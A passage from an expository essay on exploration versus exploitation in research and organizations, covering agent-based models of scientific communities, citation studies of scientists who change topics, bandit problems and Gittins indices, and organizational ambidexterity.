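|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Follower | 0% | 79% | 29% |
| Maverick | 99% | 75% | 51% |

Scientists who ignored one another now did best on both measures. Alexander and colleagues reported no mistake in the maverick rule, yet mavericks did worse in their version too, so the two programs probably differ in some other way. Alexander and colleagues also counted the discoveries of mavericks and followers separately. A hundred followers visited 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks made discoveries themselves but did not help the followers.

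Alexander and colleagues then replaced the smooth hills with a more rugged landscape, in which the value of each belief depends on which other beliefs a scientist holds. Copying other scientists' improvements made almost no difference to the final result when these values were unrelated, because a change that helped one scientist could harm another. It made progress much faster when the values followed a regular pattern. Whether scientists should copy one another's improvements therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which they usually do not know in advance.

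Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, kept the two smooth hills but changed how scientists move. Thoma thought it unrealistic for followers to repeat others' work, since a repeated discovery earned nothing in the model. In her version, "extractors" choose an unvisited square close to the best discovery they can see, while "explorers" choose one as far as possible from other people's work. She also let both see and move farther than the next square. She measured success by the share of the map's total value that a community had discovered.

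When scientists could move only one square, communities made up entirely of explorers did best for most of the search. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the value, compared with 8% for an equal mixture of explorers and extractors. With a range of three or more squares, mixed communities did best, because extractors could learn of a promising discovery some distance away and move to the area around it. Their advantage grew as the range increased to ten. Adding explorers also made results vary less. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 when 40% of the community were explorers.

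When scientists could see the whole map and move anywhere on it, a mixture was still best, but progress slowed, apparently because extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the lower one. This resembles Kitcher's chemists, who all chose the more promising method, and Zollman's doctors, who did worse when everyone saw the same results.

Thoma's model supports a division of labor more strongly than Weisberg and Muldoon's, because the mixture does best without any assumption about costs. It also includes something like De Langhe's exhaustion. Extractors never knowingly repeat a discovery while they can reach unvisited ground, so they use up the area around each success and have to move outward. The result still depends on the landscape having a few smooth hills, although it also held when Thoma tried three or four. On Alexander and colleagues' most irregular landscapes, a good discovery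 gives no clue about what lies nearby, so extractors would gain little by working near one.

In Thoma's model, the community needed both explorers and extractors, but at a range of ten squares the average extractor discovered more than four times as much value per round as the average explorer. Thoma suggested that prestige and grants for novel work might compensate explorers for this difference.

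## What happens to scientists who explore

Several studies have examined whether exploring puts real scientists at a disadvantage, as it did the explorers in Thoma's model. Their results seem to conflict, since scientists who try new things get more citations in some studies and fewer in others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies define exploring and in whether their data include failed attempts.

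### New links between chemicals

Foster and colleagues used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, to build a network that links two chemicals if they appear in the same article. They divided the network into clusters of chemicals that often appear together, and sorted the links in each year's new articles into five strategies. A jump introduces a chemical new to the network. A new consolidation links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time, and a new bridge does the same for two from different clusters. Repeat consolidations and repeat bridges are links that earlier articles had already made.

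Repeats made up 85.8% of the links published between 1983 and 2008, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed, although possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were focusing more and more on established knowledge. The figures can be read that way, but they are better evidence that scientists' habits are stable than that scientists have become more timid. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of chemicals (ten chemicals make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950), and the number of chemists does not keep pace with the number of pairs.

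Foster and colleagues also compared whole articles by the citations they received in the three years after publication. The last column of the table shows how often a riskier project would have to succeed to bring in as many citations, on average, as a repeat project with an invented 90% chance of success.

| Most novel content of the article | Average citations | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
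| Only repeat links | 8.4 | 90% |
| A new link between known chemicals | 11.0 | 69% |
| A new chemical | 12.9 | 58% |

Articles with a new chemical received about 50% more citations than repeats. But failed projects usually produce no article, so these averages mostly leave out failures. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed often enough for the extra citations to make up for the failures, and concluded that scientists who cared only about citations would do better with repeats.

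That conclusion depends on a guess about failures, because the researchers had no data on them. It is also based on citations per project rather than per year of work. Suppose that a successful project takes a year, but that the chemist can tell after three months if a project will fail. A chemist who keeps trying new chemicals with a 50% chance of success, which is below the break-even point in the table, would collect about 10 citations per year of work, while one who does repeat projects with a 90% chance would collect about 8. Whether risky work earns more citations than safe work may therefore depend as much on how soon scientists detect failures as on how often they fail.

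Prizes may be another reason to take risks. Foster and colleagues studied the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. The winners' articles from the 30 years before the award introduced new chemicals more often than the typical article did. The researchers suggested that the hope of extraordinary success leads scientists to take more risks than ordinary citations would justify. But a sample of winners cannot show how often exploring leads to a prize. If 1,000 scientists explored and ten won prizes, the sample would leave out the other 990.

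The method can also misclassify what scientists did. An article that overturns the accepted view of how two familiar chemicals interact counts as a repeat, and two chemicals count as linked even if they merely appear in the same article.

### A simulation that includes the rejections

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, could count failures because they simulated an entire research community with language-model agents. The agents all run on Qwen3-32B, and they choose topics, pick papers to submit, review other agents' submissions and write grant proposals.

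In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, each agent selects a real computer science paper from 2016 to 2025 and submits it to a simulated conference, instead of doing its own research. Three other agents score the paper from its title, abstract and topics, without knowing who submitted it, and the conference usually accepts the top 30%. The researchers gave each agent one of three strategies. Explorers favor distant topics, cautious explorers often move to nearby ones, and exploiters mostly continue with topics they know. All agents start with the same funding and reputation, and the simulation runs for ten years.

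| Strategy | Acceptance rate | Agents with at least one paper in the top tenth by citations | Agents still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 29.8% | 62% | 41% |
| Cautious explorer | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiter | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

The last column comes from a separate set of runs. Cautious explorers did slightly worse than exploiters on acceptance and slightly better on citations. Explorers did worst on every measure.

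The results for individual papers show how much a study can miss if it includes only published work. Among accepted papers, those furthest from the agent's recent work received an average of 1.98 citations within three years, and those closest to it received 0.95. But conferences accepted only 21.8% of the furthest papers and 48.0% of the closest. If rejected papers are counted as having no citations, the furthest submissions averaged about 0.43 citations and the closest about 0.46. On average, moving far gained the agents nothing, although it would appear to double a researcher's impact if only accepted papers were counted. There could be a similar loss that can't be seen in the MEDLINE articles.

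Because Jin and colleagues assigned the strategies, the differences in the table are effects of strategy, but only within the simulation. The agents submit papers that experienced people have already written, so an explorer cannot do poor work through lack of skill. Reviewing is blind, so reviewers cannot penalize an explorer for having an unfamiliar name. Explorers' lower acceptance rate must therefore come from which papers they picked and where they sent them. This simulation, like March's, leaves out the competency trap, so human explorers might do worse at first and better later, with practice.

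The survival figures also depend on the simulation's budget rules. Each agent started with 100 units of money, paid 10 for each year of research and 5 for each resubmission, received 20 from each grant, and left when its money ran out. An agent that never won a grant or resubmitted a paper could pay for exactly ten years of research. Explorers were more likely than the others to remain active early on, but fell behind as rejections and missed grants accumulated. A larger starting budget would probably have kept more of them active until the end. The 41% figure shows how a moderate disadvantage in each round can remove many people over ten rounds, but it is not an estimate of how many human explorers stay in science.

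Losing explorers also affected the range of topics the community studied. In communities made up mostly of explorers, the agents spread across more topics at first, but so many left that over the decade these communities were slightly less diverse than those with mostly cautious explorers. The average difference was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A community that recruits explorers but doesn't keep them may gain little variety in the long run.

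### Moving far and moving often

Human scientists also tend to receive fewer citations when they move far from what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far each new paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the mix of journals associated with each. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia. Larger moves were associated with fewer citations, more difficulty in publishing, and a lower chance that a paper would be in the top 5% by citations. Hill and colleagues found this penalty in many fields, at every career stage and under different kinds of funding. They also found it when they compared papers by the same person, so a tendency for weaker researchers to move more cannot fully explain it.

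During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers switched to studying the disease. Their papers about it generally had a high impact because so many people wanted the information, but the further researchers had moved from their old fields, the less impact their papers had.

*Become a better you* (2021), on the other hand, found that the more scientists' research direction changed between their early and late papers, the more their average citations rose.

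Both results could be right, because the studies measure success at different times. The ten chemists produce less at first when they switch to the new route, and more later. A scientist who changes fields may go through something similar. The first paper in the new field is far from the scientist's earlier work and may do badly. The fifth may do very well, but it counts as a small move because the scientist already has several papers in that field. A study that scores papers one at a time will then attribute the poor start to exploration and the later success to exploitation. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' study raised the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation, and thought that the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving. The reviewer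 also questioned measuring moves by journal instead of by field. Two journals may cover the same subject, so a change of journals could exaggerate the move.

Comparing early papers with late ones has problems too. It leaves out scientists who moved and then gave up research, because they have no late papers. Some of those who stayed in research may have moved to a popular field where every paper gets more citations, as *Become a better you* acknowledges. There is also evidence that scientists with few citations are more likely to change areas, and it is easier to improve by a large percentage from a low starting point.

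That evidence comes from *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023). Yang and colleagues thought that earlier studies conflicted partly because each used a single measure of exploration. If a study counts only how often scientists move, it treats a change from acoustics to lasers the same as a much smaller one from statistics to machine learning. Measuring only distance may not distinguish a scientist who makes one large leap from one who makes many small moves. Yang and colleagues therefore measured both. They counted a paper as exploratory if it covered an area absent from the author's previous five papers, and they measured the distance between two areas by how often scientists study them together.

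Their main data covered 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each. Over whole careers, those who changed areas more often had fewer citations per paper. But successful physicists were less likely to change areas, and among physicists with similar early success the relationship almost disappeared. Part of the difference in citations therefore arose because people stay with what has worked, as March would expect.

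Yang and colleagues then divided the physicists into four groups by whether they moved more or less often than most, and whether their moves were longer or shorter than most. The "conservative adventurers," who moved often but not far, made up 14%. When the researchers grouped people by their first four years of work and adjusted for differences such as early citations, conservative adventurers later received about 19% more citations per paper than those who moved rarely but far, and about 10% more than the other three groups taken together. The pattern also held in chemistry and biomedicine.

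A likely reason is that small moves let people keep most of their skills. Small moves may also stay within a tradition, so we can learn little from this result about people who abandon one.

The measure of success also favors steady performers, because Yang and colleagues averaged the logarithms of citation counts to stop a few famous papers from dominating. Suppose one physicist writes ten papers with 10 citations each, and another writes nine with 5 citations each and one with 500. The second has more than five times as many citations in total, but the first gets the higher score. Conservative adventurers also did better when judged only by their most cited later paper, so the averaging does not explain the whole result. Even so, Yang and colleagues warned that the strategy might not suit someone who hopes to win a Nobel Prize.

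To see whether anyone could adopt the strategy on purpose, the researchers looked at physicists whose behavior changed sharply after ten years. Some who had moved rarely but far became conservative adventurers, and afterward received 34.1% more citations per paper than similar physicists who had not changed. Those who changed in the opposite direction received 26.2% fewer. The researchers did not claim that the change in strategy caused these differences. The later moves and the later citations come from the same years, so success may have come before the change in strategy. A physicist with a well-known paper probably gets more invitations to work with people in neighboring areas.

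### Changing fields before a career begins

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) uses data on applicants to doctoral programs to test whether changing fields hurts scientists' careers even before they have skills and a reputation to lose. Departments were less likely to admit applicants from another discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce work with exceptional impact.

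This result will disappoint anyone who hopes that newcomers will regularly transform a field. It doesn't refute Kuhn's observation that the inventors of new paradigms are usually young or new to their field, because such inventors are very rare. Perhaps one newcomer in many thousands invents a paradigm, which would hardly change average outcomes.

Some of the admissions penalty may also reflect departments' doubts about outsiders rather than the outsiders' ability. The study found suggestive evidence that the penalty was about three-quarters smaller when one of the applicant's recommenders published in the new discipline. Such a recommender could reassure a committee but might also have helped the applicant prepare, so the finding does not show that departments were wrong to hesitate.

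### Exploring first and concentrating later

The order in which people explore and exploit may matter, as well as how much they do of each. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Lu Liu and colleagues studied hot streaks in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone's work is consistently more successful than usual, measured by auction prices, film ratings or the number of citations a paper receives in ten years.

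Liu and colleagues sorted each person's work into styles or topics and measured how evenly it was spread among them. For n works, with a share pᵢ in topic i, their measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

H is 0 if a scientist's six papers are all on one topic, about 0.61 if there are two papers on each of three topics, and 1 if each paper is on a different topic. Before his hot streak, the chemist John Fenn worked on many subjects and had an H of 0.55. During the streak, his H fell to 0.25 as he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

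In all three professions, people's work was often more varied than expected before a hot streak and more focused than expected once it began. When people moved from exploration to exploitation, the chance that a hot streak would begin was higher than normal by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These increases are relative, so a scientist who normally had a 10% chance of starting a hot streak would have a chance of about 12% with the switch. The chance was lower than normal when people explored without then exploiting, or exploited without exploring first.

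This seems to favor alternating between exploration and exploitation over doing a constant amount of each, but success could lead scientists to concentrate, rather than the reverse. Suppose that scientists try various topics until one works, and then stay with it. Every success would then come at the end of a period of exploration and the start of a period of exploitation, even if concentrating did nothing to improve the work. Scientists who had found nothing good would still be exploring, so exploration alone would be associated with failure. Concentrating on one of their existing topics would not give them a hot streak.

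Scientists were less likely to settle on the most cited or most recent topic they had explored, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that they were just following their latest hit. They may have recognized promise that citations did not yet show. But the first big success of the streak could still have persuaded them to stay.

Liu and colleagues also found that scientists worked in smaller teams than usual before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. That could help them, because a small team can drop a bad idea without wasting much work and a large one can develop a good idea quickly. The larger teams could also be a result of success, which attracts collaborators and money.

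The study controlled for stable differences between people and for their career stage, and the pattern held in different scientific fields. The sample still leaves out people whose exploration ended their careers early, and a young scientist deciding whether to explore would want to know about them too. Artists, for example, needed at least 15 works and a ten-year career to be included.

### What citations leave out

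All of these studies of scientists use citations to measure success, but citations measure attention better than discovery. A modest paper in a crowded field can easily get more citations than an important one in a field with thirty members. Scientists who move to a new field may also lack an audience there, so their citations could fall even if their work is as good as before.

These studies may also have counted citations for too short a time. Foster and colleagues counted them for three years, Yang and colleagues mainly for five, and Liu and colleagues for ten. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit went unexplained for far longer than ten years. If exploration tends to pay off late, as March argued, then counting citations over short periods will make it look less valuable than it is.

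Some researchers have tried to measure originality more directly. One method counts a paper as disruptive if later articles tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, explorers had the lowest share of disruptive papers, at 39.8%. But nearly all the papers that scored zero had no citations, and among cited papers the three strategies were about equally disruptive, so the measure mostly reflected whether a paper had attracted attention. Yang and colleagues describe another study, of human scientists, in which changing topics was associated with more disruptive and more novel work, though sometimes with fewer citations. Exploring could therefore benefit science even when it hurts a scientist's citation record.

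### Funding that tolerates failure

If exploration benefits science more than it benefits the explorer, funders could change the rewards. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, James Evans, one of Foster's coauthors, proposed funding people instead of projects, so that each scientist could combine safe and risky work. He also suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did. A scientist interviewed by Inside Science about one of Evans's papers thought that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than innovation, but he agreed that very little truly innovative research gets past a panel of established scientists.

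*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists and medical researchers in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and leaves its investigators free to experiment. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, have short review cycles and goals fixed in advance, and scientists who fail have trouble renewing them.

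The institute chooses outstanding people, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mostly reflect that selection. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared the investigators with NIH-funded scientists of similar accomplishment, giving more weight to those who looked most like people the institute would appoint. They also compared changes over time instead of levels. For instance, if investigators went from two highly cited articles a year to four after their appointment, while similar scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one highly cited article a year.

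Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested the program had led them to explore new lines of work.

This is better evidence about cause and effect than a correlation between moves and citations, because it shows what happened when scientists' incentives changed. But it was not an experiment, and the institute's selection committee may have noticed promise that publication records did not show and picked people who were about to do their best work anyway. The scientists were also already exceptional, and people with less impressive records might use the same freedom less well.

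Even if the program caused the improvement, exploration may not have been the reason. Investigators had longer to work, fewer fixed goals and less to fear from failure, all at once. They may have produced better articles because they tried new things, or because they spent less time writing applications and could finish what they had started. A funder could find out more by choosing at random among equally good applicants and varying only how long they have before their first review.

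## How much exploration is right

The time a funder allows before the first review affects both how much exploration is worth doing and how much people dare to do. The best share of effort to devote to exploration depends on how long the group can use what it learns, what its rivals are doing, how fast its environment changes and how well early results predict later ones.

### Three tries or four

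A small bandit problem shows the effect of time exactly. One option succeeds 60% of the time. Nobody has tried the other, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The aim is to get as many successes as possible.

Before any tries, the unknown option has a 1/2 chance of success. After s successes in n tries, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A success on the first try therefore raises the chance to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. The gambler learns nothing from using the known option, so once it is the better choice, it stays that way. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) uses the same fact to solve larger problems by working backward from the end.

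Suppose three tries are left and the gambler starts with the unknown option. If it fails, the gambler switches to the known option and expects 1.2 successes from the other two tries. If it succeeds, the gambler uses it again, with a 2/3 chance of success. A second success raises the chance on the last try to 3/4, while a failure sends the gambler back to the known option. Those two tries are worth

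2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367

and the whole plan is worth

0.5 + (0.5 × 1.367) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.783

Using the known option three times gives 1.8, so exploring is slightly worse.

With four tries, a success on the first leaves three more. The gambler uses the unknown option again, and then has two tries worth 3/4 each if it succeeds or 0.6 each if it fails. Those three tries are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2), or 2.067. The whole plan is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 2.067) + (0.5 × 1.8), or 2.433, compared with 2.4 for the known option, so adding the fourth try reverses the decision.

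| Tries left | Known option every time | Unknown option first, then the best choice each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.369 |

Exploring the unknown option can add at most 8 successes per 100 tries on average, however long the session. There is a 40% chance that it is better than the known option, and in those cases its success rate averages 80%. Someone who learned its rate in advance would average (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.68 successes per try, compared with 0.6 from the known option alone.

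Even with ten tries, the gambler should give up the unknown option if the first try fails. If its true success rate is 80%, one gambler in five will drop it and never find out how good it was. An organization stuck with a worse method may therefore have explored the right amount and been unlucky.

### The Gittins index

With several unknown options, working backward soon becomes impractical because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. In the 1970s John Gittins found a method that avoids this for problems in which later rewards count for less. If each success counts three-quarters as much as one on the previous try, the discount factor is 0.75. This is equivalent to a game that has a 25% chance of ending after each try, and so lasts four tries on average.

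Gittins's method gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index, and the gambler always uses the option with the highest one. To find it, imagine that the only alternative is a known option with success rate λ. The advantage of having the unknown option available is

V = max(p − λ + γE[V′], 0)

where p is its present chance of success, γ is the discount factor and E[V′] is the average advantage after the next result. The index is the lowest λ at which V is zero, so that the gambler no longer gains anything by trying the unknown option. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarize the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

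*Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some of Gittins's 1979 values for a discount factor of 0.75. An untried option has an index of 0.6211 if every success rate is equally likely. Its expected success rate is only 0.5, so the chance to learn about it adds about 0.12, just enough to beat the known option. One success raises the index to 0.7465, and one failure lowers it to 0.4256.

A longer horizon raises the index. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves, for payoffs that follow a bell curve, that a very patient chooser's index is close to the highest average payoff the option could plausibly have. The more time someone has, therefore, the more they should judge an unfamiliar method by how good it might be rather than how good it probably is.

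The index rule is optimal only under strict conditions. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) states that the player must use one option at a time, the unused options must not change, and the payoff must depend only on the option in use. The ten chemists from earlier sections break the first condition if they split between two routes, and the last if practice on one route helps with the other. The rule can also fail when there are several unknown options and a fixed number of tries. Scully and Terenin accept that the optimality result is fragile, but describe problems outside these conditions where the rule still does very well.

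### Whether the old method remains available

Unlike the gambler, who keeps every success, a group looking for one good method needs only the best it finds. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with Pandora's box, a problem from the economist Martin Weitzman. In a version with the chemists, the chemists have a route that yields 10 grams and can test two others before choosing one. Route A has a 1/2 chance of yielding 14 grams, and Route B has a 1/5 chance of yielding 18. Each yields nothing if it fails. Each test uses resources worth 1 gram of product.

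On average, Route A yields 7 grams and Route B 3.6, far less than the old route. Both are still worth testing because the chemists can return to the old route if a test fails. They should test B first, although it is less likely to work. If they stop as soon as a test succeeds, starting with B is worth 11.4 grams and starting with A is worth 11.3. A route's index is the fallback yield, g, at which testing it would just break even. Solving (14 − g)/2 = 1 gives 12 for A, and solving (18 − g)/5 = 1 gives 13 for B.

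If testing meant giving up the old route for good, perhaps because the staff who knew it would leave, the chemists should test neither alternative. So a group that can keep its current method running can reasonably try methods that are unlikely to work and would be too risky for a group that had to abandon its own.

### Competing to be first

The gambler and the chemists care only about their own results, but the competitors in March's second model care about how they rank against each other. Each competitor's results follow a bell curve.

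Ten competitors whose results follow the same bell curve each have a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them doubles the standard deviation of its results but keeps the same average, its chance rises to about 24%, while each of the others falls to about 8.5%. Its chance of coming last also rises to about 24%, because the curve is symmetrical. With 99 rivals instead of nine, the same change would raise its chance of coming first from 1% to about 11%.

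If two competitors have the same average, each wins half the time, whatever their spreads. A wider spread can help the weaker of two competitors, but not enough to make it the favorite. A competitor whose average is one standard deviation below its rival's wins about 24% of the time, or 33% if it doubles its spread.

In the group of ten, the competitor with the doubled spread could let its average fall by almost 1.2 of its rivals' standard deviations and still come first 10% of the time, but it would then come last about 45% of the time. Higher variance makes both extremes more likely, so a firm in a market where the winner takes nearly everything might accept that trade-off, but a hospital that would lose its license for having the worst results should refuse it.

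March thought competition of this kind could counteract the drift toward exploitation. Weaker competitors will gamble because they have little chance otherwise, and stronger ones may have to gamble too to stay ahead. As the number of rivals grows, winning depends more on getting an extreme result and less on average ability and effort.

Exploration doesn't always increase spread in a way that helps. March pointed out that bell curves are a special case, and that winning a race depends on the chance of an exceptionally good result. A new method that usually works a little worse and occasionally fails completely increases spread but not the chance of winning. The model also assumes that competitors' results are independent. If all ten adopt the same new method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so none gains much advantage.

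### When the world keeps changing

Faster change in the world can raise or lower the value of exploration. Old knowledge goes out of date sooner, which is why people often assume that more exploration is needed, but new knowledge does too, so there is less time to use it.

In the bandit problem, the best amount of exploration rises when the unknown option's success rate changes occasionally, but falls when it changes very often. Suppose the gambler has 100 tries and the known option always succeeds 60% of the time. If the unknown option's rate never changes, one period of exploration at the start is enough. If it changes to a new random value every ten tries, and the gambler knows this, the gambler should explore ten times, once for each value. If it changes every three tries, exploring is never worthwhile, because three tries are too few to make up for the tries spent exploring.

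Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, found this pattern in a simulation of organizations that chose among ten options for 500 periods. Each organization estimated an option's success rate from its own past results, and chose it with a probability proportional to e^(10q/τ), where q is the estimate and a higher τ means more exploration. An organization is about seven times as likely to choose an option it rates at 0.8 as one it rates at 0.7 when τ is 0.5, but less than three times as likely when τ is 1.

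In a stable world, the best τ was 0.56. The researchers then added shocks that gave each option a 50% chance of getting a new success rate. As shocks became more frequent, the best τ rose until they came about once every 100 periods, then fell. When shocks came in 8% of periods, an option kept the same rate for only 25 periods on average, which left little time to profit from finding a good one. March had also found that new people with new beliefs helped in a changing world, but he tried only one fairly low rate of change.

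Posen and Levinthal also found that organizations switched options more often in a changing world, even if τ stayed the same. The options they had rated highly got worse, so their estimates of the options moved closer together and they had less reason to prefer any one. An organization that decides to explore more because its market is changing may therefore be adding to an increase that has already happened.

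The best τ also depended on the direction of change. It was higher when shocks tended to improve the options as a whole. The organizations saw their favorite option improve and attributed this to the option itself, without noticing that the neglected ones had improved as well.

Posen and Levinthal's main business example is the American car industry after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply and then fell. General Motors invested in the Volt, an electric car, while Ford concentrated on more efficient gasoline engines and a version of its European Fiesta. When the Volt went on sale in 2010, gasoline was too cheap for the car to make economic sense to buyers. But Posen and Levinthal admit that later price increases might still make the investment worthwhile. The example shows how change can reduce the return on exploration, but a comparison of two companies so soon afterward isn't enough to establish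 that Ford chose better.

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, objected that the simulated organizations never forgot anything. If an option has succeeded 80 times in 100 and its success rate then drops to 20%, its average will take about 50 more tries to fall to 60%. They let organizations discard the older half of an option's record, which was more likely the more the two halves differed. In their fuller version, the organization then also reset to 50% its estimates of options it had stopped trying.

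These organizations did much better in a changing world. Their best τ fell overall as shocks became more common, without the initial rise that Posen and Levinthal had reported. In a run of 5,000 periods, the best τ in the original model also fell steadily as shocks became more common, once there were any shocks. This strengthens the case that rapid change makes deliberate exploration less valuable, but it does not mean that the organizations should stop exploring. Resetting old estimates also gives neglected options another chance, so some of the exploration now comes from the rule for forgetting instead of from τ.

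### When early results mislead

All of these models assume that even an early result is an unbiased sample of what an option can do. But a new method often does badly at first because nobody has practiced it, and this can greatly increase the time a group needs.

Suppose the first try with the unknown option always fails, and the option then behaves as it did in the original problem. Exploring now loses an expected 0.6 of a success before the gambler learns anything, so it is worthwhile only with at least 15 tries, instead of 4. With 15, a gambler who knows that the first try always fails can expect 9.013 successes from exploring, compared with 9 from the known option. A gambler who takes the failure as evidence will drop the unknown option immediately and can expect only 8.4, fewer than if they had never explored.

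Misleading failures also do more lasting harm than misleading successes. If an option looks better than it is, people keep using it and eventually find out, but if it looks worse, they stop using it and get no more evidence. When LiCalzi and Marchiori reran the original simulation in a stable world, with τ at 0.5, after 500 periods organizations had tried about eight of the ten options fewer than 15 times each. Some of these were probably good options that had failed the first few times.

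Some methods produce nothing useful until several steps are complete, so the result of one step is a poor guide to the value of the whole. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, argue that for such problems, always acting on current beliefs can do worse than sometimes departing from them, even in the near term. This can happen even when the beliefs are unbiased, because they may describe only part of the problem. For example, a chemist who judges each step of a new synthesis by the grams it produces might reject an intermediate compound that makes the next step much easier.

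How a group should respond to poor feedback depends on the kind of problem it has. *Cautious Exploitation* distinguishes problems of discovery, where a good action is hard to find among many, from problems of evaluation, where it is hard to judge an action already found. A group with a discovery problem needs to try more things, while one with an evaluation problem may need to try fewer things for longer or find a better test.

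Suppose the chemists give up 0.2 grams to run a pilot that reveals whether Route B will work, and then run the full test only if it will. The route's index rises from 13 to 16. If the pilot reveals nothing but they have to run it anyway, the index falls to 12. Better early tests can therefore justify more exploration even if the new methods are no more promising than before.

### What an organization would need to know

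To use these results, an organization would first have to estimate its horizon, which is how long it will continue this work or how long what it learns will stay true, whichever is shorter. A laboratory with ten years of funding has a two-year horizon if its methods will be obsolete in two years, and so does a safety group that expects AI to make its work irrelevant that soon. The organization would then need to know how long a new method takes to learn. If learning it would take longer than the horizon, the organization can reject the method without knowing how good it might eventually be.

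An organization would also need to know how good its present method is, what a trial would cost and whether it could return to the old method afterward. These facts are the easiest to find because they mostly concern the organization itself. The payoffs are harder to describe. A company may talk as if it has to be first when second place would still be profitable, or treat a failure as harmless when it would hurt customers. Before deciding how much variance to accept, it should compare the values of first, middling and last place and check whether its rivals are taking the same risk.

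The hardest fact to establish is how well early results predict final ones. An organization could check how its successful projects were doing after three months, but it won't know how the projects it dropped at that point would have turned out. It could estimate this by continuing a few apparent failures, ideally chosen at random, and seeing how many recover.

Even people who have many of these facts seldom use the mathematics. Clinical trials are a standard example in research on bandit problems, and they have a countable number of patients and often a clear measure of success. Yet *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) reports that little of the theory had been used to design actual trials. An organization with vaguer goals is unlikely to calculate an exact share of effort for exploration. It can still vary its estimates one at a time to see which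 would change its decision, and focus on checking those.

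## Organizing for both: research on ambidexterity

An organization that knows roughly how much it wants to explore still has to decide who will do it and when. Ambidexterity, literally the ability to use both hands well, is an organization's capacity to both exploit and explore. Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, trace the term to a 1976 paper by Duncan, who described innovation as a stage of search followed by a stage of refinement. In 1996 Tushman and O'Reilly argued that a company could do both at the same time. According to Kerry and DeSimone, Tushman and O'Reilly did not cite March, although researchers on ambidexterity now use his terms.

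There are three main designs. In structural ambidexterity, separate units explore and exploit under one senior team. In contextual ambidexterity, which Gibson and Birkinshaw described in 2004, individuals divide their time between exploring and exploiting. In sequential ambidexterity, the whole organization alternates between the two.

Suppose the ten chemists want to devote a fifth of their effort to the new route. Two of them could work on it full time, or all ten could work on it for one day a week or about ten weeks of the year. In the earlier example, a chemist starts the new route at 20% skill and gains 5 percentage points with each month of practice. Two full-time chemists would reach 80% skill after a year and could each make 16 grams a month, compared with 10 by the old route. If all ten share the work, each gets only 2.4 months of practice, reaches 32% skill and could make 6.4 grams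 a month. The group would see the new route beat the old one within a year only if two chemists worked on it full time. But the other eight would still be beginners at the new route and would have to agree to switch.

### Three companies

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, used a separate unit, Nespresso, to sell coffee in capsules. Nestlé already sold Nescafé instant coffee through supermarkets, but Nespresso needed different skills because it sold capsules directly to customers for use in special machines. Nestlé supplied the money and the original invention, and Nespresso became one of the group's best-known brands. Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, report that Nespresso remained fully autonomous for more than two decades.

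A separate unit can also make discoveries that the rest of the company does not use. In 1970 Xerox opened a research center in Palo Alto, far from its copier business. Researchers there developed the laser printer, which made Xerox a great deal of money. They also developed an early personal computer with windows and a mouse, but other companies profited from it far more than Xerox did. Executives probably found the printer easier to value because it was close to what Xerox already sold.

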